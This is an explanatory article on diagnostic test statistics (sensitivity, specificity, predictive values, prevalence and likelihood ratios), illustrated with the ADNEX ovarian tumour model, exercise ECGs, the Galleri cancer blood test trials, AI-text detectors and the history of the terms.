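# Sensitivity and specificity versus predictive values: conditioning on the outcome or on the prediction

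## Four proportions from one table of results

Sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and negative predictive value are four measures of how well a yes-or-no classification agrees with the truth. They apply to blood tests and scans, and equally to spam filters and computer models that predict disease. Every case has an *outcome*, which is whether it truly has the condition sought (or will develop it), and a classification, which is *positive* or *negative*. Sensitivity and specificity measure the share of cases with a given outcome that the test classified correctly. The predictive values measure the share of cases with a given classification whose outcome agrees with it. People confuse the four measures partly because they all come from the same results.

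### One count, several totals

ADNEX (Assessment of Different Neoplasias in the Adnexa) is a statistical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. As Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2024) explain in *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, it combines three clinical facts (the woman's age, her level of the blood marker CA125, and whether she attends a specialised cancer centre) with six features of the ultrasound image, such as the size of the mass. Doctors can use the estimate to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery, or decide whether to refer her to a cancer centre.

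Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, applied ADNEX to 894 women with an ovarian tumour who had joined a study between 2015 and 2019. They classified a woman as positive, or flagged her, if her estimated probability of malignancy was 10% or higher. Setting the classifications against the outcomes gives a two-by-two table:

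| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** (estimate of 10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| **Negative** (estimate below 10%) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| **Total** | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Take the 414 women in the upper left cell, who had a malignant tumour and whom the model flagged. They make up 46% of all 894 women, 95% of the 434 women with a malignant tumour, and 72% of the 578 women with a positive result. The count stays at 414 throughout, while the group that it is a share of changes. A share within a restricted group is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given that another holds. In symbols, with the upright bar read as "given":

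P(positive | malignant) = 414/434 = 95%

P(malignant | positive) = 414/578 = 72%

The 95% is the model's **sensitivity**, the share of cases with the condition that the test classifies as positive. Its denominator is all the women with malignant tumours. **Specificity** is the matching figure for the other column, the share of cases without the condition that the test classifies as negative. Here it is 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours, or 64%. On the day of the scan, neither a woman nor her doctor could know which column she belonged to, because the diagnosis came only after a surgeon had removed the tumour and a pathologist had examined it.

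The 72% is the **positive predictive value** (PPV), the share of women classified as positive who have the condition. The **negative predictive value** (NPV), the share of women classified as negative who do not have it, is 296 of 316, or 94%. The denominators are the row totals of the table. A woman knows her row as soon as the model returns its estimate, but she does not know her column, and the predictive values give the probabilities for that. Van Calster and colleagues write that sensitivity and specificity "condition on the future and look back in time", whereas PPV and NPV condition on the prediction and look forward. Machine-learning researchers call sensitivity *recall* and PPV *precision*.

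Error rates also depend on which total is used. The 164 flagged women with benign tumours are 36% of all women with benign tumours. This is the *false positive rate*, which equals one minus specificity. The same 164 women are 28% of all flagged women, and someone could call either figure "the rate of false alarms". The 20 malignant tumours that the model missed are 5% of the malignant tumours and 6% of the negative results, so confusing the two totals would barely change the percentage in this table.

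In *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, Trevethan (2017) traces the mistake of reading sensitivity as a PPV to what logicians call confusion of the inverse. An animal with four legs is probably not a dog, even though a dog probably has four legs. One of his examples is a screening test from research on shoulder pain with a sensitivity of 96% and a PPV of 15%. It detected nearly everyone who had the condition, but most of the people it flagged did not have it. Someone who made the same mistake with ADNEX would tell a flagged woman that her chance of malignancy was 95%, when it is 72% according to the table.

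### Prevalence

The bottom row of the table also gives the *prevalence*, the proportion of women who had a malignant tumour, which was 434 of 894, or 49%. Psychologists and philosophers call this the base rate. It describes a group of patients and does not depend on the model, so it would still have been 49% if the researchers had replaced ADNEX with a coin toss.

Prevalence can differ greatly between clinics. *Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI* (Karlsen, Dreisler and colleagues, 2026) reports malignant tumours in 8% of women at Danish general hospitals and gynaecology practices, and in 44% at the specialised centre to which those clinics refer suspicious cases. Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, uses prevalence to relate sensitivity and specificity to the predictive values.

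A two-by-two table does not always show the prevalence, however. *Biostatistics*, a tutorial on such tables, reprints the results of an old blood-sugar test that Remein and Wilkerson tried on 70 diabetic patients and 510 presumably healthy people. The test was positive in 56 of the diabetics, a sensitivity of 80%, and negative in 461 of the others, a specificity of 90%. Dividing 56 by the 105 positive results gives 53%, but this is not the PPV for any real population, because the numbers of people with and without diabetes were fixed in advance. With 700 diabetics instead of 70, the same arithmetic would have given about 92%. Statisticians call a study with numbers fixed in this way a *case-control design*. In a *cohort design*, which takes people as they come and then finds out their outcomes, the reader can divide along the rows as well as down the columns.

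### Where the true outcome comes from

A study needs some way to decide whether each case belongs in the "malignant" or the "benign" column. The method it accepts as settling the outcome is its *reference standard*. Many authors used to write "gold standard", but Trevethan reports that "reference standard" has become more common because the supposedly definitive methods have faults.

For a woman who has surgery, the reference standard is the examination of the removed tissue. Many women with an ovarian mass never have surgery, and until recently nearly all validation studies left them out. Van Calster, Valentin and colleagues (2020) included them in *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer*. For women without surgery, the reference standard was repeated clinical and ultrasound examinations over about 12 months. The models' predictions used only information from the first scan. The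 outcome remained uncertain for 486 of 4,905 women (10%), mostly because there was too little follow-up information, and the researchers estimated those outcomes statistically.

The four proportions also depend on how malignancy is defined. Some ovarian tumours are "borderline", neither plainly benign nor invasive. All 47 validation studies that Barreñada and colleagues reviewed counted these as malignant. If the studies had counted them as benign, women with these tumours would have moved from the left column of each table to the right, and the four proportions would generally have changed with the same model. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* concludes more generally that where nobody can determine the condition with certainty, a study can establish only how well the test and the reference standard agree.

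### Moving the cut-off

The rows of the table also depend on the choice of cutoff. ADNEX produces a probability, and a cutoff of 10% separates the positive group from the negative group. Many laboratory tests similarly apply a cutoff to a measured concentration. ADNEX studies use the 10% cutoff most often. It reflects a judgement that missing a malignant tumour does much more harm than operating too extensively on a benign one, and clinicians from different countries have proposed cutoffs from 5% to 40%.

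Lowering the cut turns some negative results positive but no positive results negative. Sensitivity rises if any of the newly flagged women have malignant tumours, and specificity falls if any have benign ones; otherwise, each stays the same. Flagging all 894 women would give a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of zero and a PPV equal to the prevalence of 49%, so a high sensitivity quoted alone is not evidence that a test is good.

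The same 894 women provide a less extreme example. More of their tumours were malignant than ADNEX had predicted, so in a 2024 analysis Van Calster and colleagues also tried a corrected version of the model, which raised the probabilities but kept the women in the same order of risk. Keeping the cut-off at 10% after this correction has the same effect as lowering it on the original scale. The corrected model flagged 13 more malignant tumours and 105 more benign ones, so sensitivity rose from 95% to 98% and specificity fell from 64% to 42%. PPV fell from 72% to 61%, and NPV rose from 94% to 97%.

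Karlsen and colleagues published counts for a series of cutoffs. The figures below cover the 587 women at the Danish general hospitals and practices, 44 of whom had malignant tumours. The specificities were calculated from the published counts.

| Cut-off | Women flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 494 | 100% | 17.1% | 8.9% | 100% |
| 5% | 186 | 88.6% | 72.9% | 21.0% | 98.8% |
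| 10% | 121 | 72.7% | 83.6% | 26.4% | 97.4% |
| 20% | 69 | 59.1% | 92.1% | 37.7% | 96.5% |
| 30% | 44 | 50.0% | 95.9% | 50.0% | 95.9% |

Moving the cut from 5% to 10% would have spared 58 women with benign tumours a referral but missed seven more malignant tumours. With only 44 malignant tumours, the sensitivity estimates are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval at the 10% cut runs from 57% to 85%), but raising the cut can never increase sensitivity or reduce specificity, whatever the sample. At the 10% cut, PPV is far lower than it was for the 894 women, as expected where malignant tumours are so much rarer. Sensitivity is also lower, which prevalence alone does not explain.

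PPV and NPV usually move in opposite directions as well, but they don't have to. At the Danish specialised centre, raising the cutoff from 25% to 30% reclassified 13 women as negative, two of whom had malignant tumours. That is 15%, compared with 17% of the women already in the negative group, so NPV rose slightly. PPV rose too.

### Three views of what to report

Researchers disagree about which of these numbers should describe a test. Some favour sensitivity and specificity. *Analysis of Predictive Values Based on Individual Risk Factors in Multi-Modality Trials* treats these as characteristics of the test itself, independent of how common the disease is. Others favour predictive values, because a clinician with a result in hand wants the probability of disease given that result. Habibzadeh (2025) argues in *Diagnostic tests performance indices* that sensitivity and specificity do not provide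 this probability. A third view is that neither pair is essential. Van Calster and colleagues would have researchers judge a model by the probabilities it gives to individuals and by whether acting on them does more good than harm.

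## How prevalence changes what a positive or negative result means

Researchers disagree about whether to report sensitivity and specificity or the two predictive values, but they agree on how to calculate the predictive values from sensitivity, specificity and the prevalence of the condition. This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed when prevalence changes, which researchers dispute.

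### Counting people

Doctors use an exercise ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity during exertion, to look for narrowed coronary arteries. NPS's explainer for clinicians, *The sensitivity and specificity of tests*, gives the test a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% and applies it to two hypothetical groups. In one, a group of 100 clinic patients, 50 have narrowed arteries. The test is positive in 30 of those 50 and in 5 of the other 50, so the PPV is 30/35, or 86%.

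The other group is a community sample of 1,000 people, of whom 100 have narrowed arteries. The test is positive in 60 people with the disease and in 90 of the 900 without it, so the PPV is 60/150, or 40%. (NPS counts 100 false positives instead of 90 and gets 38%.) The test is the same, but the PPV is lower than in the clinic because there are nine healthy people for every person with the disease, instead of one, and each healthy person has a 10% chance of a false positive. The NPV rises from 45/65 (69%) in the clinic to 810/850 (95%) in the community.

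In the community sample, a positive result raised the probability of disease from 10% to 40%. That is not enough for a diagnosis, but it may well be enough to justify a further test, so NPS goes too far in concluding that testing this sample did nothing for diagnostic certainty.

A much better test has the same problem when prevalence is lower. The table shows the results of a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity in a population of one million.

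| Prevalence | People with the condition | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

From the top row to the bottom, false positives only double, because the number of people without the condition only doubles. True positives fall by a factor of 5,000. PPV drops sharply mainly because there are fewer real cases to find, while the number of false positives stays close to 1% of the whole population.

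### Bayes' theorem

The same count works with proportions in place of people. True positives make up a share of the population equal to sensitivity × prevalence. False positives make up a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). PPV is the true positives divided by all the positives:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

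This is Bayes' theorem applied to a test, and the matching formula for a negative result is:

NPV = [specificity × (1 − prevalence)] / [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

Balayla (2020), in *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*, uses the first formula to plot PPV against prevalence. The curve starts at zero, where nobody has the condition, and ends at 100%, where everybody does. For any useful test, it bows upwards in between. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, as with a coin toss (50% each), the curve is a straight line on which PPV equals prevalence, so a positive result doesn't change the probability that someone has the condition.

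For one patient, the formula uses the *pre-test probability* in place of prevalence. This is the probability that the patient has the condition before the result is known, and the *post-test probability* is the probability afterwards. If a doctor knows only which population a person comes from, the pre-test probability is the prevalence in that population, but doctors usually know more. NPS points out that an exercise ECG is far more informative in middle-aged men who smoke and have high blood pressure than in the community at large, because the condition is more prevalent among these men.

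### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The formula becomes simpler in odds. The odds of a condition are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the true positives by the false positives gives the odds after a positive result:

(sensitivity × prevalence) / [(1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

This is the product of two fractions. One is prevalence / (1 − prevalence), the odds before the test. The other is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), the *likelihood ratio* of a positive result, which is how many times more probable a positive result is in people with the condition than in people without it. Hence:

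post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

A positive exercise ECG has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.1, or 6, so it multiplies the odds of disease by six in both the clinic and the community. In the clinic, the odds rise from 1:1 to 6:1, a probability of 86%. In the community, they rise from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%.

A negative result has its own likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. It is below 1 for a useful test, because a negative result should make the condition less probable. For the ECG it is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, which cuts the odds by a little more than half. A clinic patient with a 50% probability of having the condition before the test still has a 31% probability after a negative result.

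### The prevalence at which half of the positives are wrong

PPV is exactly one half when the true positives and the false positives are equal in number:

sensitivity × prevalence = (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the break-even point:

break-even prevalence = (1 − specificity) / (sensitivity + 1 − specificity)

For the test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, half of positive results are false at a prevalence of 0.01/1.00, or 1%. For the exercise ECG, this prevalence is 0.1/0.7, or 14%, which lies between the community's 10% and the clinic's 50%. For ADNEX at the 10% cut-off, with the error rates found in the 894 women, it is 27%. Below these prevalences, most positive results are false. Whether to act on a positive result also depends on how harmful the next step is, since a 9% chance of a dangerous disease can justify a harmless scan without justifying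 an operation.

Balayla defines a different reference point, the "prevalence threshold", at which the curve of PPV against prevalence bends most sharply. At that point, a small fall in prevalence lowers PPV by the same number of percentage points. Below it, PPV falls faster than prevalence does. For the nasal swab test for COVID-19, with an assumed sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 99%, the threshold is 9.3%. Because fewer people than that were infected at any one time, Balayla infers that a significant share of positive swabs were false. But a prevalence below the threshold does not establish this, since with the same error rates PPV is still 83% at a prevalence of 5% and falls to one half only at about 1%. Knowing how many positives were false in a given month would require the actual prevalence among the people tested.

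### Why specificity matters so much for rare conditions

Suppose the condition affects one person in 1,000 and engineers can improve one feature of the 99%/99% test. The last row of the table shows a test that finds only half of the cases.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a positive result | PPV at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99 | 9.0% |
| 100% | 99% | 100 | 9.1% |
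| 99% | 99.9% | 990 | 49.8% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 500 | 33.4% |

Raising sensitivity to 100% adds ten true positives per million people to the 990 already found, which barely changes the PPV because there are 9,990 false positives. Raising specificity to 99.9% removes nine-tenths of those false positives. At that specificity, even a test that misses half of the cases has a PPV more than three times that of the original test.

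Balayla also finds that specificity has the greater effect, and supports this by noting that it appears more often than sensitivity in the formula for the threshold. A better reason is that the likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, so it depends on the proportional change in each. A sensitivity of 99% can hardly rise, but a false positive rate of 1% can still fall tenfold or a hundredfold. Such a fall would multiply the odds after a positive result by the same factor whether the condition is rare or common. At a prevalence of 50%, though, the PPV of the original test is already 99%, so the fall would add less than one percentage point.

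Sensitivity can matter considerably to what a positive result means. If a test finds 30% of cases, raising its sensitivity to 60% doubles the odds that someone who tests positive has the condition, just as halving the false positive rate would.

### High NPVs that cost nothing

A negative predictive value (NPV) can be high simply because the condition is rare. If one person in 1,000 has a condition, someone who tells everyone they are healthy, without testing them, is right 99.9% of the time. A coin toss has the same NPV. The baseline for judging an NPV is therefore one minus the prevalence, which is the probability of being healthy before the test.

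In the Danish general hospitals and practices, a negative ADNEX result at the 30% cut-off lowered a woman's risk of malignancy from 7.5% to 4.1%. This is a smaller change than the NPV of 95.9% might suggest.

Stating the remaining risk instead of the NPV makes the effect of a negative result easier to see. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a negative result from the 99%/99% test lowers the risk of disease from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 99,000. The same result raises the probability of being healthy from 99.9% to 99.999%, which looks like a tiny change. At a prevalence of 50%, the test has a lower NPV, 99%, even though a negative result lowers the risk from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100.

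### Testing again

A positive result for a rare condition usually leads to another test. The post-test probability from the first test then serves as the pre-test probability for the second. Among the million people of whom 1,000 have the condition, the first test gives 990 true positives and 9,990 false positives, a PPV of 9%. If only these people take a second test with the same accuracy, 980 of those with the condition and about 100 of those without it test positive again. Requiring two positive results therefore raises the PPV to 91%, but it also misses ten more people who have the condition.

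This calculation multiplies the likelihood ratios of the two tests, which is correct only if their errors are independent among people with the condition and among people without it. For example, someone who got a false positive on the first test must be no more likely than any other healthy person to get one on the second. Repeating the same test on the same blood sample may badly violate this assumption. If a harmless substance in the blood caused the first false positive, it will probably cause another.

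The PPV after a second test depends on how many of the first test's false positives recur. If the second test again flags all 9,990 healthy people, PPV stays at 9%. If it flags half of them, PPV is 16%. Even if it flags only one in ten, PPV is 50%, compared with 91% if the two tests' errors were independent. A second test is therefore more useful if its errors have different causes from the first test's. After a suspicious blood test, doctors often turn to a scan or a tissue sample, which is also usually more accurate. NPS describes this sequence for liver disease, where blood tests and ultrasound raise the probability of hepatitis until a potentially hazardous biopsy is worthwhile.

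When a screening programme tests healthy people every year and follows up any positive result, each round adds new false positives. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a healthy person has about a 10% chance of at least one false positive in ten years.

### One blood test for many cancers

Galleri, a blood test made by the American company GRAIL, screens people without symptoms for more than 50 types of cancer by examining DNA fragments in the blood for chemical patterns typical of cancer. Any single cancer is rare in these people, but the prevalence of having any one of the 50 or more is higher. Testing for all of them at once therefore makes a positive result more likely to be correct, as does the test's very high specificity, which keeps false positives down.

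The largest trial is NHS-Galleri, in England's National Health Service. It enrolled about 142,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77 and randomly assigned half of them to have the test. Participants gave three blood samples over two years, alongside the usual screening (NHS-Galleri). GRAIL (2026) reported 1,801 positive results, of which 937 were followed by a cancer diagnosis, for a PPV of 52.0%. Specificity was 99.55%. Sensitivity was 30.7% for all cancers diagnosed within 12 months of a blood draw, and 54.7% for 12 types chosen in advance, including lung, bowel and pancreatic cancer.

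These rates are enough to reconstruct the whole table. If 937 is 30.7% of the cancers, there were about 3,050 cancers across some 197,000 tests, a prevalence of 1.55% per test. Out of every 10,000 tests, in round numbers:

| | Cancer diagnosed within 12 months | No cancer diagnosed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 48 | 44 | 92 |
| **Negative** | 107 | 9,801 | 9,908 |
| **Total** | 155 | 9,845 | 10,000 |

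The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.307/0.0045, or about 68, so a positive result raises a person's probability of having cancer from 1.55% to roughly 52%. The increase is large, even though the test misses most cancers, because the false positive rate is low. The break-even prevalence, at which half of positive results are right, is 1.4%, just below the prevalence in the trial. If the error rates stayed the same in a younger population with a prevalence of 0.5%, only about a quarter of positive results would be right. GRAIL recommends the test for adults at elevated risk, such as those aged 50 or older.

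A negative result changes the estimated risk of cancer much less. The NPV is 98.9%, but 98.45% of all tests were followed by no cancer diagnosis. A negative result therefore lowers the risk from 1.55% to 1.08%, or by about a third. NHS-Galleri's *How accurate was the test?* names two measures as important to an individual: the chance of a positive result, and the chance that a positive result means cancer. But over 99% of the tests were negative, and people who receive a negative result also need to know how much risk remains.

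This came up when advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met in September 2026. According to ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026), the agency's chief reviewer stressed that the test had missed two of every three cancers diagnosed over the following year and had falsely reassured many patients. A consumer advocate warned that people with a negative result might put off seeing a doctor about symptoms. The reviewer's fraction and the 98.9% come from the same table. Of the 155 people with cancer, 107 had a negative result, but there were 9,908 negative results in total. The same article says that about two-thirds of positive results proved to be cancer, which does not match the trial's 52.0%. The panel voted 7 to 2, with one abstention, that the potential benefits outweighed the risks. The FDA's decision was still pending in October,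 when Kelly (2026) collected cancer specialists' views in *5 doctors weigh in on the promise, limitations*.

PPV was higher in the first round of NHS-Galleri, at 58.0%, than over all three rounds. The first round found cancers that had built up undetected before the trial, while later rounds could find only cancers that had appeared since or that earlier rounds had missed. If the test's error rates did not change between rounds, a prevalence of about 2% in the first round would account for the 58%. Balayla describes a related "screening paradox" in which, if screening leads to treatment that prevents disease, prevalence falls and the test's PPV falls with it.

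Repeated testing also increased the number of people with false alarms. The false positive rate was 0.45% per test, but the 864 false positives affected about 1.2% of the roughly 71,000 people assigned to testing, if nobody had more than one.

PPV was higher in PATHFINDER 2, a North American study of 35,878 adults aged 50 and over with no clinical suspicion of cancer (LabMedica, *Multi-Cancer Test Boosts Detection When Added to Standard Screening*, 2026). The trade magazine CLP gives a PPV of 60.3%, eight points higher than in England, with a specificity of 99.6% and a sensitivity of 39.3% for all cancers. These figures imply a prevalence of about 1.5%, close to that in England, so prevalence does not explain the higher PPV. The difference in sensitivity explains most of it, because with England's prevalence and specificity, a sensitivity of 39.3% would give a PPV of 58%.

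All these figures depend on how the studies established who had cancer. People with a positive result had further examinations, while most cancers in people with a negative result were found only through symptoms or ordinary screening. If the test missed a slow-growing tumour and nobody found it within a year, the result counts as a true negative, which makes sensitivity look higher than it was. Follow-up examinations can also miss a cancer, as GRAIL notes, and the positive result then wrongly counts as false.

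A PPV above one half also doesn't show that screening helps people. The main aim of the NHS-Galleri trial was to reduce combined diagnoses of stage 3 and stage 4 cancer in the 12 chosen types. The rate was 3% higher in the tested group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% lower to 14% higher). Stage 4 diagnoses alone were 14% lower. GRAIL calls that result "nominally statistically significant", whereas Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, describes it as not significant. It is weak evidence, because its confidence interval only just excludes no difference and it was a secondary result in a trial that had missed its main goal.

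Screening found 1,173 cancers in the tested group and 290 in the control group (The ASCO Post, *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*), but nobody yet knows whether all the cancers Galleri found would have caused harm, or whether finding them earlier prolongs life. The trial's results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *Nature Medicine* in September 2026. Levin-Scherz quotes the accompanying *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial, whose answer to whether the test was ready for population-wide screening was an unambiguous "no".

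### Detectors of AI-written text

A teacher who runs essays through a detector of AI-written text has to do the same calculation, but the prevalence is harder to find out. Here the condition is that an AI system wrote the essay, and the prevalence is the share of such essays among those checked. That share can differ from one class to the next, and students have reason to hide it.

A hypothetical detector flags 90% of AI-written essays. The table gives the share of flagged essays that AI wrote, for three assumed false positive rates.

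| Share of essays written by AI | PPV if 0.1% of human essays are flagged | PPV if 1% are flagged | PPV if 5% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 65% | 27% |
| 20% | 99.6% | 96% | 82% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

If a detector flags 90% of AI-written essays and 1% of student-written ones, a school where AI writes 2% of 1,000 essays would see about 28 flags, about ten of them on students who did their own work. A school where AI writes half of 1,000 essays would see 455 flags, and only five would be wrong. A student who writes honestly has a 1% chance of being flagged in either school, but a flag is much stronger evidence of AI use in the second. To judge how likely a flag is to be right, a teacher needs some idea of how common AI use is as well as the detector's error rates.

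An unflagged essay is more likely to be AI-written where AI use is common. If AI writes half of the essays, about 9% of the unflagged ones are AI-written, compared with 0.2% in the school where AI use is rare.

Running a flagged essay through a second detector may add little. If both programs react to plain, regular sentences, both will flag a student who writes that way, just as a harmless substance in the blood can cause a false positive in two runs of the same laboratory test. Earlier drafts, or a conversation with the student about the essay, are more useful because their errors would have other causes. Whether errors are independent also affects who is falsely flagged over a school year. With a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors, an honest student who hands in 20 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. If the errors follow writing style instead, most honest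 students will never be falsely flagged, and a few will be flagged repeatedly.

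## The case for sensitivity and specificity as the properties of a test

A test with the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere still has a lower PPV where the condition is rarer. Some researchers conclude that sensitivity and specificity are the properties of the test, while a PPV describes the test together with the people who took it. People who develop and compare tests also have practical reasons to prefer sensitivity and specificity, and some of those reasons hold even if the two rates vary somewhat from place to place.

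### From syphilis tests to chest X-rays

Both terms come from immunology. Wassermann and his colleagues published the first blood test for syphilis in 1906. The American Society for Microbiology's *A Brief History of Laboratory Diagnostics for Syphilis* explains that antibodies in an infected patient's blood formed complexes that used up complement, a group of blood proteins that would otherwise have destroyed the red blood cells added as an indicator. If the red cells stayed intact, the result was positive. Immunologists of the time held that every true antibody was specific, meaning that it reacted to one disease and no other. Specificity therefore described a chemical reaction before it came to mean the percentage of healthy people who test negative.

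This origin helps explain why doctors expected the percentages to be constant. If syphilis is a single, definite disease and the reaction responds to it, the test should work equally well in any clinic. According to a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, medical researchers traditionally treated both measures as fixed properties of a test and assumed that patients with the same disease were very much alike.

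Many writers date the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" to 1947. Feinstein, in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, credits them to Jacob Yerushalmy, a statistician who worked on tuberculosis control in the United States. Doctors had measured both proportions decades earlier, but Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, gave them their modern definitions. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly diagnosing positive cases, and specificity is the probability of correctly diagnosing negative ones.

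He wanted to know which kind of chest X-ray was best at finding tuberculosis in mass surveys. About 1,200 residents of a Veterans' Administration institution each had four X-rays in succession: on 35-millimetre film, on 4-by-10-inch stereoscopic film, on 14-by-17-inch paper and on 14-by-17-inch celluloid, the usual standard. Five specialists read all four sets independently. Two to three months later, they read the celluloid films again.

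The readers disagreed widely. Out of 1,256 celluloid films, one reader picked 50 as suggesting tuberculosis and another picked 100. On each of the other three kinds of film, one specialist missed between 24% and 30% of the people he had called positive on celluloid. Most of this apparent failure came from the reader rather than the film. When Yerushalmy compared the specialist's two readings of the same celluloid films, he found that in one reading the specialist had missed 22% of the people he called positive in the other.

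Yerushalmy also had no independent way of knowing who was truly positive. Measuring the sensitivity of an X-ray technique requires a list of the people with signs of tuberculosis, and only the X-rays could supply that list. He called this "a vicious circle". If he had taken celluloid as the standard, he would have been assuming that it was always right, and no other film could have appeared better.

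Yerushalmy solved this by pooling the readings. Each person had 20 readings (four films, each read by five readers), and he counted the 62 people with at least 11 positive readings as positive. For each type of film, the five readers could therefore have made 310 correct positive readings. They made 250 on celluloid (81%) and 259 on each of the other three types (84%), so he concluded that no technique was better at finding cases.

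A majority vote could have hidden a strength of celluloid, since a shadow visible only on celluloid would have received at most five votes. Yerushalmy looked for such cases outside the 62 and found four people whom at least three readers had called positive on celluloid. He found eight or nine such people for each of the other films, so the vote had not put celluloid at a special disadvantage.

He left specificity for another publication, but his counts allow a rough estimate. If everyone outside the 62 was free of signs of tuberculosis, the average reader would have wrongly flagged about 33 people on 35-millimetre film and 19 on celluloid. The films were equally good for finding cases, but readers using the smallest one would have sent more healthy people for further examination.

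### Stable and frequency-dependent properties

In 1981, clinical epidemiologists at McMaster University published guidance for doctors on reading studies of diagnostic tests. They listed sensitivity and specificity as "stable properties" and the predictive values, prevalence and overall accuracy as "frequency-dependent properties". They accepted that doctors are mainly interested in the predictive values, but wanted sensitivity and specificity reported because doctors can use them to forecast the predictive values in their own practices.

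They showed this with an exercise ECG study of 195 men, 104 of whom had marked narrowing of the coronary arteries. They then imagined using the test on a less carefully selected group, with the same number of diseased men and five times that many healthy men.

| | Men in the study | Less selected group |
|---|---|---|
| Men tested | 195 | 624 |
| Men with narrowed arteries | 104 (53%) | 104 (17%) |
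| True positives | 55 | 55 |
| False positives | 7 | 42 |
| Sensitivity | 53% | 53% |
| Specificity | 92% | 92% |
| PPV | 89% | 57% |
| NPV | 63% | 91% |

The original study's PPV of 89% would be badly wrong for the second group. If sensitivity and specificity had not changed, a doctor could combine them with a rough estimate of prevalence in that group to get the right PPV.

The McMaster group also used the two measures to decide who should have the test. A 45-year-old man with atypical chest pain had a 46% probability of narrowed arteries, which a positive result raised to 85% and a negative one lowered to 30%. Doctors could use the result to decide whether he should have an invasive examination of his arteries. For a 62-year-old man with typical angina, the probability was already 94% and a negative result lowered it only to 89%, so testing him made little sense. The group could use the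 same pair of numbers for both men because, unlike a single PPV from the study, they could be combined with each man's own probability of disease.

*Clinical validity* (Bossuyt, 2010) describes an earlier argument of this kind, which Ledley and Lusted made in *Science* in 1959. They wrote that medical knowledge can support probabilities such as the probability that someone with a disease tests positive, but not the probability that a particular patient has the disease. The idea is plausible because a narrowed artery affects the heart's electrical activity in the same way no matter how many other people have one.

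A footnote to the McMaster example shows how the forecast can fail. About one in six women in the same ECG study had narrowed arteries, the same proportion as in the imagined group. The test's sensitivity in these women was 50% and its specificity 78%, which the McMaster group described as close to the men's values. But at that specificity, 22% of healthy women had a false positive, compared with 8% of healthy men. The women's PPV was 33%, compared with the forecast of 57%. The McMaster group also warned that a study should include mild as well as severe disease, along with disorders that doctors commonly confuse with it, so they did not mean "stable" to cover every change of patients.

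### Studies that choose how many people are ill

A case-control study, like the old trial of the blood-sugar test, cannot show the PPV for any real population. Researchers still use the design because it needs far fewer people when a condition is rare. If a condition affects 1% of people, a cohort study would have to give about 10,000 people both the new test and the reference standard to find 100 with the condition. A case-control study can recruit 100 people who have it and 100 who do not.

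Suppose a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. A case-control study of 100 people with the disease and 100 without it will find about 90 true positives and 10 false positives, a PPV of 90%. Among 10,000 people from a general population in which 1% have the disease, the same test would give 90 true positives and 990 false positives, a PPV of 8%. The PPV is higher in the study because the researchers recruited equal numbers of people with and without the disease.

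Sensitivity does not depend on that decision. Recruiting twice as many people with the condition roughly doubles both the true positives and the false negatives, so the share of cases detected stays at 90%. Likewise, specificity does not depend on the number of people without the condition. For this reason, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) checklist *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* tells readers who see a predictive value to ask whether the study's prevalence represents their own patients.

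Using the results elsewhere, however, assumes that the test errs about as often on the people recruited as on those who will take it in practice. *Clinical validity* warns that a study whose control group consists only of healthy people will overestimate accuracy. Patients with other illnesses may produce many more false positives than healthy volunteers do, and doctors need to tell those patients apart from people with the condition. A case-control design removes the effect of an artificial prevalence but cannot correct for an unrepresentative choice of people.

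### Comparing tests from different places

Differences in prevalence can also make PPV misleading when researchers compare tests. Suppose a hospital tries a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% on patients of whom half have the condition. A general practice tries another test, with 95% for both, on patients of whom 5% have it. The hospital's test has a PPV of 80% and the practice's test a PPV of 50%. Anyone who chose by PPV would pick the hospital's test, even though its false negative and false positive rates are both four times as high.

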